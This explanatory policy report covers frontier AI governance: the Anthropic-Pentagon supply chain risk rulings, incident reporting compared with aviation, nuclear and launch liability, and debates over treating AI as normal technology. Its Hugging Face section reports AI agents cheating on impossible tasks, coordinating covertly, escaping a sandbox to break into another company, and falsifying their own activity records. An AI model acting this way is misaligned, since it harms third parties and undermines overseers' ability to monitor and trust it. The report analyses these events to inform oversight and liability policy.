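On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not comparable. The Pentagon had also broken the law's procedures. Its notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the Pentagon's own rules required it to come from the undersecretary for intelligence. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

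Lin also found that the designation violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions trained into Claude, its past refusals and the dispute over the military operation gave the Pentagon ample support for the designation. He found no violation of free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won the 2025 contract. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed.

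Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", and she observed that Congress wrote the law with hostile nations and other bad actors in mind, according to Courthouse News. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

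The difference in wording explains part of the split. "Any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary", and Anthropic could "manipulate" its own model without being an adversary. But in the 2018 law "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read such a phrase as covering only similar acts. Without that limit, the definition could apply to almost any software company that updates its product and refuses a contract term.

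The two courts disagreed about free speech after looking at the same events. Katsas's timeline is partly persuasive, since years of advocacy brought no penalty. But the two usage limits had also been in force for most of that time without anyone calling them a security risk. Amodei's public refusal both expressed an opinion and rejected the Pentagon's terms, so the timing alone cannot show which of the two led to the punishment. Michael's memo is better evidence because it lists the publicity as a reason, and it favours Lin's conclusion.

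The Pentagon's case is also weak on the requirement to consider milder measures. It could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic and bought from another supplier, which Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* treats as the ordinary course and contrasts with what the Pentagon did. The government replied that Claude would still have reached its systems through subcontractors. That concern is fair, but a clause in new contracts barring Claude from particular weapons or networks might have addressed it without the public label. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth, because other customers would leave too.

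The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and ban it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It does not revive Hegseth's wider boycott or Trump's order to other agencies, which Lin had ruled against. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20. On that date Morse judged a rehearing likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

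### Whether a supplier may set terms of use

A company that sells the Pentagon a missile has no say over where the military fires it. The government owns the missile, and the maker's remaining rights mostly concern designs and repair manuals. If AI models are weapons, Anthropic was asking for a say over their use that no arms maker gets.

Federal purchasing rules, by contrast, require agencies to buy commercial software under the licence offered to the public, unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. Limits on use are therefore normal in software contracts, but the government can decide that they don't meet its needs and buy elsewhere.

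Satellite internet may be the closest comparison to frontier AI, because the supplier keeps running the service after the sale. SpaceX provided its Starlink service to Ukraine in 2022, then restricted its use for controlling drones. Its president said the company had never intended Ukraine to use it as a weapon. The Pentagon responded by negotiating for more control. It signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and it also buys a military version called Starshield.

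Terms of use are also common in the arms trade, but governments set them. Countries that buy American weapons must agree to limits on using the weapons and passing them on to others. In 2022 Switzerland stopped Germany from sending Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, even though Germany had owned it for years. Officials who answer to voters imposed those limits, and AFPI relies on that distinction.

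The Pentagon's objection is most convincing against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. A fixed limit that both sides accept in advance is much less of a problem, because commanders can plan around it and use another model for the forbidden task. Other developers accepted the "all lawful use" term, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Because the Pentagon had these alternatives, Anthropic's terms gave the company little power over military decisions.

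If only one company could supply a model the military needed, its terms would matter far more. The government would have a better reason to use the Defense Production Act, but a blacklist would make no sense, because it would cut the military off from its only supplier. Congress could also decide how far AI may be used in surveillance and autonomous weapons. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, whereas Anthropic's two limits stopped applying once the Pentagon changed supplier.

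## Reporting, investigating and paying for accidents

Approval, inspection and supplier security reduce accidents but can't prevent them all. Aviation has the most developed system for learning from accidents, and nuclear power and spaceflight have the most detailed rules on who pays for them. AI had only limited arrangements for either when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

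On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no channel for warning TWA's.

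In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots might not confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA staff remove identifying details, then send out warnings and add the reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not apply to accidents or crimes, or to pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

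Near misses are useful because they are far more common than crashes, and investigators can learn from them before anyone is killed. Suppose crews make a certain mistake once in 10,000 flights, and one in 1,000 of those mistakes ends in a crash. Ten million flights would then produce about 1,000 mistakes and one crash. Investigators who studied only crashes would have a single case to learn from.

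Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data from their flight recorders, without identifying individual pilots, in a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The pooled data may show dozens of unusually steep approaches to an airport when a single airline has noticed only three and thought nothing of them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the crashes themselves. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 because a regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident, as in the TWA case, where the FAA had been slow to clarify confusing air traffic terms. The board can subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA join investigations as "parties" and provide engineers, but the board excludes lawyers and insurers. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommends changes, which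 the FAA can reject.

The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and federal law bars anyone from using its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims can still use the facts its investigators collect. Separating investigation from liability makes witnesses more willing to talk and lets the board consider causes that no court would punish, such as a badly worded manual.

### Whether the learning system made flying safer

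Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. From 1997, a joint government and industry team in the United States used pooled data to choose safety measures. The team reported that the risk of death fell by 83% within about a decade.

Aircraft and pilot training improved over the same period, with more reliable engines, better simulators, and devices that warn of other aircraft. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the reporting system in later crash statistics. Reports also lead to better equipment, so the two effects are hard to separate even in principle.

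Airlines everywhere fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was about 36 times that in the safest group. Better aircraft cannot explain most of that gap. But the safest countries also have better airports, maintenance and training, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of good institutions in general than for that of incident reporting.

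A reporting system can also collect warnings that nobody acts on. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

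### Reporting deadlines for infrastructure

Infrastructure operators usually must report within hours or days, so that officials have a chance to limit the damage. An American nuclear plant must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour of declaring it. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Staged reports suit a crisis because on the first day the operator often knows only that something is wrong.

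American operators don't yet have a comparable general duty. The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The rule would give companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

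Many companies asked CISA to cover fewer incidents and to match other agencies' rules. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that fitting the rule into existing requirements had received "a lot of attention". Borrowing from aviation, CIRCIA also bars agencies from penalising a company on the basis of its report alone, and bars anyone from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit.

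CIRCIA places the duty to report a break-in on the organisation that suffers it. Hugging Face might have had to report the July attack if the rule had been in force and covered it, but the fact that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company would not by itself have required OpenAI to report.

### What AI developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

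| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | The same | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
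| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Who investigates | Developer; attorney general can sue | Developer; attorney general can sue | Developer; AI Office can demand documents and test the model |

None of the three has an equivalent of the NTSB. In California, a report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law posted by Counsel Stack. The state must review each report, but the law's reporting section gives it no new power to inspect the company. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names.

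*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's new office can write rules requiring further information after an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The oddest gap is that California and New York require developers to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos 5 and used them quietly, neither law would require Anthropic to report it. The EU code would require a report within five days.

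California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This comes closer to reporting near misses, but it covers the company's assessments rather than individual events. An engineer who sees an AI agent bypass a control still has no reporting system like NASA's.

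### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Some agents were given tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They looked for ways to cheat and found a shared system where they could leave each other messages. They then got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face.

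Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. KQED reported that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to report the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) bases this argument on the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed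 to make them attack a real company. But the break-in did limited financial damage, far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the laws count as catastrophic.

A California official told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena object, convincingly, that the law makes reporting depend on findings a developer often won't have yet, because it can't know whether an incident involves deception or greater danger until someone has investigated it. Aviation avoids the problem by letting people report anything that seems unsafe and leaving the analysis to others.

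The EU code fits the case better because its cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks. But OpenAI could have argued that the code did not cover the unreleased model that took part, since the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market.

### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

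The investigation corrected early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's in July, that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Some agents also worked out how to falsify parts of their own activity records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all minor. Developers rely on such records to monitor agents, so this finding may matter more than the break-in.

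OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It restricted the period to June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the terms of the arrangement. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise.

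METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing judgements, although it stands by its findings. METR was unusually open about this, and OpenAI gave it more access than any law required, but investigators who depend on companies inviting them back have an incentive to soften their criticism.

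### What an independent board would have done differently

A board like the NTSB would have chosen the dates and questions itself. It would almost certainly have started with the warnings in May, asking who saw them and why the tests continued. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records and questioned managers under oath. OpenAI's engineers would have helped establish the facts, but the company could not have edited the conclusions. The board could also have criticised state or federal agencies if their rules had contributed.

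A board would then have addressed its recommendations to the whole industry. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. A board could compare these cases and look for a shared cause, such as a common training method, which neither company could easily find alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries that trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fix would work.

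The main argument against copying the NTSB exactly is that its full investigations usually take a year or more, while METR published 36 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. Aviation investigators already do something similar, normally issuing a preliminary report within 30 days. An AI board would also need staff who understand how models are trained, and either its own computing power or a right to run tests on the developer's machines.

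In 2022 the US government set up a weaker form of accident investigation board for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and industry experts but could not issue subpoenas. In 2024 it published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose poor security had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An AI board would need a statute that gives it subpoena power and protects its members from being dismissed in the same way.

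In response, California Governor Newsom ordered new AI safety rules on September 18 that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed it, but in August the company asked California to go beyond incident reporting, Fortune (2026) reported.

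### A national security incident regime

Ortega groups frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as "security-critical" and proposes federal incident rules. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to dangers such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case.

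Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a person without security training find and exploit software flaws. If a user with no such training does so with the model's help, that is an incident even if nobody is harmed. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and read the relevant documents. It could also require every relevant developer to fix the weakness, as the FAA can with an airworthiness directive.

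This definition solves much of the problem with California's law, because it covers near misses and ties them to something the developer has already written down. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably have met it.

But the developer writes the claims, and vague claims are harder to weaken, so an agency would have to reject a case that merely asserts that the model is "reasonably secure". The definition could also produce a flood of reports, since people find new jailbreaks all the time. It would help to require reports of the most severe incidents within 24 hours and a monthly list of the rest.

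Ortega's rules would apply only after public release, so they would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in in July. He accepts that developers could write similar cases for internal use, and the break-in is a strong reason to require this. His agency would also both investigate accidents and order repairs, which aviation keeps separate. That would make it faster than the NTSB, but it might be reluctant to find fault with its own earlier decisions.

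### Suing over the break-in

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state says OpenAI told its lawyers that the company had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI developer has the same problem.

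The state wants an injunction, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the injunction could matter far more than the penalties.

A victim seeking damages would more likely sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. Few tugs had them, but the court still found the owners at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Fifteen years later the same judge, Learned Hand, put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

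B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. It is therefore no complete defence for OpenAI that other developers have the same problem. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards can carry legal weight in the same way.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the state can prove that control failed dozens of times before July, that would raise P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, and make a cheap sandbox harder to justify.

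Negligence law works badly when an accident costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a $500 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But a company with $20 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by just $200 million, and an owner who thought only about money would not pay for it.

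### The layers of nuclear insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this problem for American reactors. It provides money in three layers.

1. Each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all the reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15.8 billion.
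3. Above the total of about $16.3 billion, operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out whom to sue. After a very serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, and victims need only show that the accident harmed them. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of cover. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ten trillion yen, several times the American limit.

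In an essay on nuclear insurance, Reddy argues that the scheme also made reactors safer. Insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants, and the second layer gives every owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run theirs. Reddy says this shared liability was part of the reason the industry founded INPO, its inspection body, though fear of a shutdown probably mattered more. The liability cap weakens the incentive for safety because, as Kierans and colleagues point out, it limits what operators pay but not how much damage an accident can do.

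### Insurance for rocket launches

Launch companies have a similar arrangement, which Congress created in 1988. The FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each licence. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The company must insure itself against public claims up to that amount, with a limit of $500 million. It must also carry up to $100 million of insurance for damage to government property.

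If claims exceed the insurance, the government can pay up to the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The company is liable for anything above that. Congress would have to approve the money, and it authorizes this arrangement only for limited periods. The government has never had to pay. The company, its customers and their contractors must also agree not to sue one another over their own losses, which prevents years of litigation over a destroyed satellite.

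The launch scheme leaves the company with more of the risk from the worst accidents than the nuclear scheme does. It also depends on a calculation that the FAA can make, because engineers know roughly how much debris a rocket produces and how many people live beneath its path.

### The military contractor's defence

A company that builds equipment to the government's design can sometimes avoid liability altogether. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. Service members generally can't sue the government for injuries on duty, so Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that his son couldn't escape because the hatch opened outwards against the water.

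In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The Court reasoned that officials sometimes accept a risk for military reasons, and that suing the supplier would indirectly punish their choice.

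AI developers would often struggle to meet the first condition, because the Pentagon can approve a drawing of a hatch but nobody can write a specification for billions of weights. If the Pentagon buys an ordinary commercial model that then misidentifies a target, the developer will have made most of the relevant design choices. The defence would be stronger if officials had ordered a particular feature. If the Pentagon ordered a developer to remove a refusal from its model, the developer warned of the danger in writing, and someone died as a result, a court might well protect the company.

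The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, which gives developers another reason not to search thoroughly for them. Government testing before purchase would help, as would limiting the defence to companies that report their incidents.

### Tracing the cause and limiting the loss

In the Hugging Face case, the cause was fairly easy to trace because OpenAI had records of what its agents did. Most harm from misuse would be harder. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempted cyberattack succeeds from 10% to 15%. Out of 100 attempts, 15 succeed, and ten would have succeeded anyway. For any one victim, the chance that the model made the difference is

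(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 1/3

Civil courts normally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an AI model was responsible for five of 15 attacks, each with one victim, and nobody can tell which five, all 15 victims would lose because each could show only a one-in-three chance that the model was responsible.

Reddy suggests statutory presumptions, which require a court to assume a cause unless the company disproves it. As a precedent, the US government has since 2000 compensated nuclear weapons workers with cancer if radiation was at least as likely as not to have caused it, using the high end of the estimated range to give workers the benefit of the doubt. Alternatively, the developer in the example above could pay a third of each victim's loss. Both options would need good data on how much a model helps attackers, which is one more reason to collect incident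 reports.

The size of the loss is the harder problem for insurers. A reactor accident is worst near the plant, and a falling rocket hits one place. But in 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours and caused about $10 billion in damage. A flaw in a widely used AI model could likewise harm thousands of policyholders at once, and an insurer can pay claims only if most of its policyholders are unharmed. Reddy also notes that, unlike reactor designs, AI models change quickly and have no record of past catastrophes that insurers could use to set a price.

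A shared pool would be difficult too. Five frontier developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the reactor owners' second layer. They might watch one another more closely, but the disaster the pool has to pay for could also bankrupt one of them. Foreign companies could stay out, and so could anyone who modifies a published model. A reactor owner controls who enters the plant, but a developer that publishes open weights has no such control over who uses them. Making the original developer pay for every later use would probably end the publication of open weights.

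The nuclear rules on security transfer better. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that others cause if poor security made it possible. A developer that failed to stop thieves copying its weights, or agents escaping a sandbox, had control of the system when the theft or escape happened. Congress could make developers pay for the resulting harm without proof of negligence and require them to insure against it up to a fixed sum. Launch-style insurance could work for risky experiments, because each has a start, an end and a responsible company. However, a regulator would have to set the amount by judgement instead of calculation.

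Tougher liability also makes companies less willing to report incidents. California says OpenAI told the state about its 80-odd losses of control, and that number now appears in a complaint against the company. Other developers have probably noticed that what they report can be used against them. Aviation law protects voluntary reports of near misses and keeps investigators' conclusions out of court, but lets victims use the facts. An AI law could do the same, provided that reports lose their protection, as pilots' reports do, when they involve an accident, a crime or a deliberate violation.

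## Where frontier AI differs from aircraft, weapons and power grids

Some features that make AI hard to insure also complicate export control, approval and inspection. Critics disagree about whether these features invalidate the whole comparison with older strategic technologies or only parts of it.

### The case for the comparison

Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, write that advanced AI has moved from commercial software to technologies "viewed as strategic national assets". They connect this shift to AI agents that have broken out of test environments and argue for independent oversight.

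Military use is the clearest evidence for their view. The Pentagon relied on Claude so heavily that removing it became a major legal dispute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Frontier AI is also unusually easy for a government to control because so few companies build it. The US Commerce Department took two leading models off the market worldwide with a letter to one company, and a few more letters would have covered the other frontier models.

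Like aircraft and reactors, frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, but its developer may take longer to learn of an incident. An airline learns of a crash within hours. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) finds that OpenAI apparently took about a week to learn of the break-in at Hugging Face.

In August, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that frontier companies should stop "grading their own homework" and accept the outside verification that other high-stakes industries rely on. That argument depends on the harm AI could cause, not on its strategic status. Food factories, for example, also have outside inspectors but are not considered national assets.

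### "AI as normal technology"

The best-known case against special treatment is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, spreading slowly through the economy while people keep control of important decisions. They want governments to prepare society to absorb harm and recover from it, an approach they call resilience.

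They reject "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can have powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences to build or release models, and bans on open weights. They argue that the know-how has already spread too widely, and that criminals would ignore a licensing rule. Limiting the number of suppliers would also leave more software dependent on the same model, so a single flaw could expose all of it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defences such as email filters, faster software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work whichever model an attacker uses.

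In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Aircraft certification is precautionary, but it is fairly ordinary by this test because Congress created it and the burden falls on the company whose aircraft might crash. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 meets all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could help defenders prepare.

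Events since the first essay have supported some of its claims better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a dangerous system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important work. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but they could reach a real company from it. The essay also argued that accidents mostly hurt the country that adopts AI carelessly, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering their safety standards. But agents that reach the internet can damage a company abroad as easily as one at home.

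Resilience also requires a great deal of government funding and coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Congress and federal agencies are bad at both, and they want to fix that. Until the government improves, a hospital with outdated software remains exposed, and a temporary restriction on the most dangerous models may be its only protection.

One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that slow early effects do not show that later effects will be slow. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because faster progress makes it more urgent to strengthen defences. Investing in these defences is therefore worthwhile whether progress is slow or fast, but restrictions are harder to justify without first deciding which to expect.

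### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue this more fully in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They write that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. They add that even a crude, old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is merely worse than a new one.

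Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their argument is therefore against treating AI like a bomb and supports comparing it with aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that, for accidents, the right comparison is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons.

Researchers who compare AI to nuclear technology rarely want to copy the whole system of nuclear governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the technology's early years, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. It found that much of the works' value did not depend on the two technologies being alike.

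Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, as in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts Cold War deterrence to rivals that can sabotage each other's AI projects. Others cite the early proposals for international control of atomic energy as evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) denies that AI is comparable to nuclear weapons but calls for a research institution like RAND, which developed much of early nuclear strategy.

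Nuclear history also offers warnings for AI regulation. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Soviet spies had also infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. One author in the review concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for safety work later.

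Hatz found writers most optimistic about domestic safety rules, where they did recommend adapting particular mechanisms, such as operator liability and incident reporting. Her favourable view of the nuclear comparison is partly explained by her selection of works. She included only those that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which was likely to leave out writers who found nothing worth borrowing.

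### Weights cost almost nothing to copy

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, while a country that steals the drawings of a fighter jet still needs factories, special alloys and years of practice to build one. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once copies are in circulation, any control that acts on the model is weaker, including recalls, repair orders and export licences.

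Controls on chips can still limit large-scale use and training of frontier AI, but they are less able to stop someone from running a single copy of a model. Holding an 800-gigabyte model takes at least ten NVIDIA H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or three if the user compresses the weights to a quarter of their size and accepts some loss of quality. A small criminal group could rent that many. Running a hundred thousand copies at once, or training the next model, takes a large data centre.

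Chip controls can slow a state competing at the frontier even if some chips get through, because such a state needs far more chips than a criminal does. Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips into China and expect suppliers to become less concentrated. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities out of public reach, and they are right about small groups.

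Security duties on the developer become more important because there is no remedy after a theft. Rules for the company's computers and staff apply while it still has the only copies of the model.

### One model has countless uses

Engineers list every function of an aircraft, but nobody could do this for a model that drafts contracts, tutors children and repairs software. This makes it less effective to approve a model for a stated use, or to license its export based on what the buyer plans to do.

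It also limits what a model can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A criminal may ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive message. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the criminal's own software connects them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and browsers.

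The phishing argument is weaker when one agent carries out the whole attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A developer that hosts such an agent can see it move from one computer to the next and stop it, although a careful attacker might split the work among several accounts.

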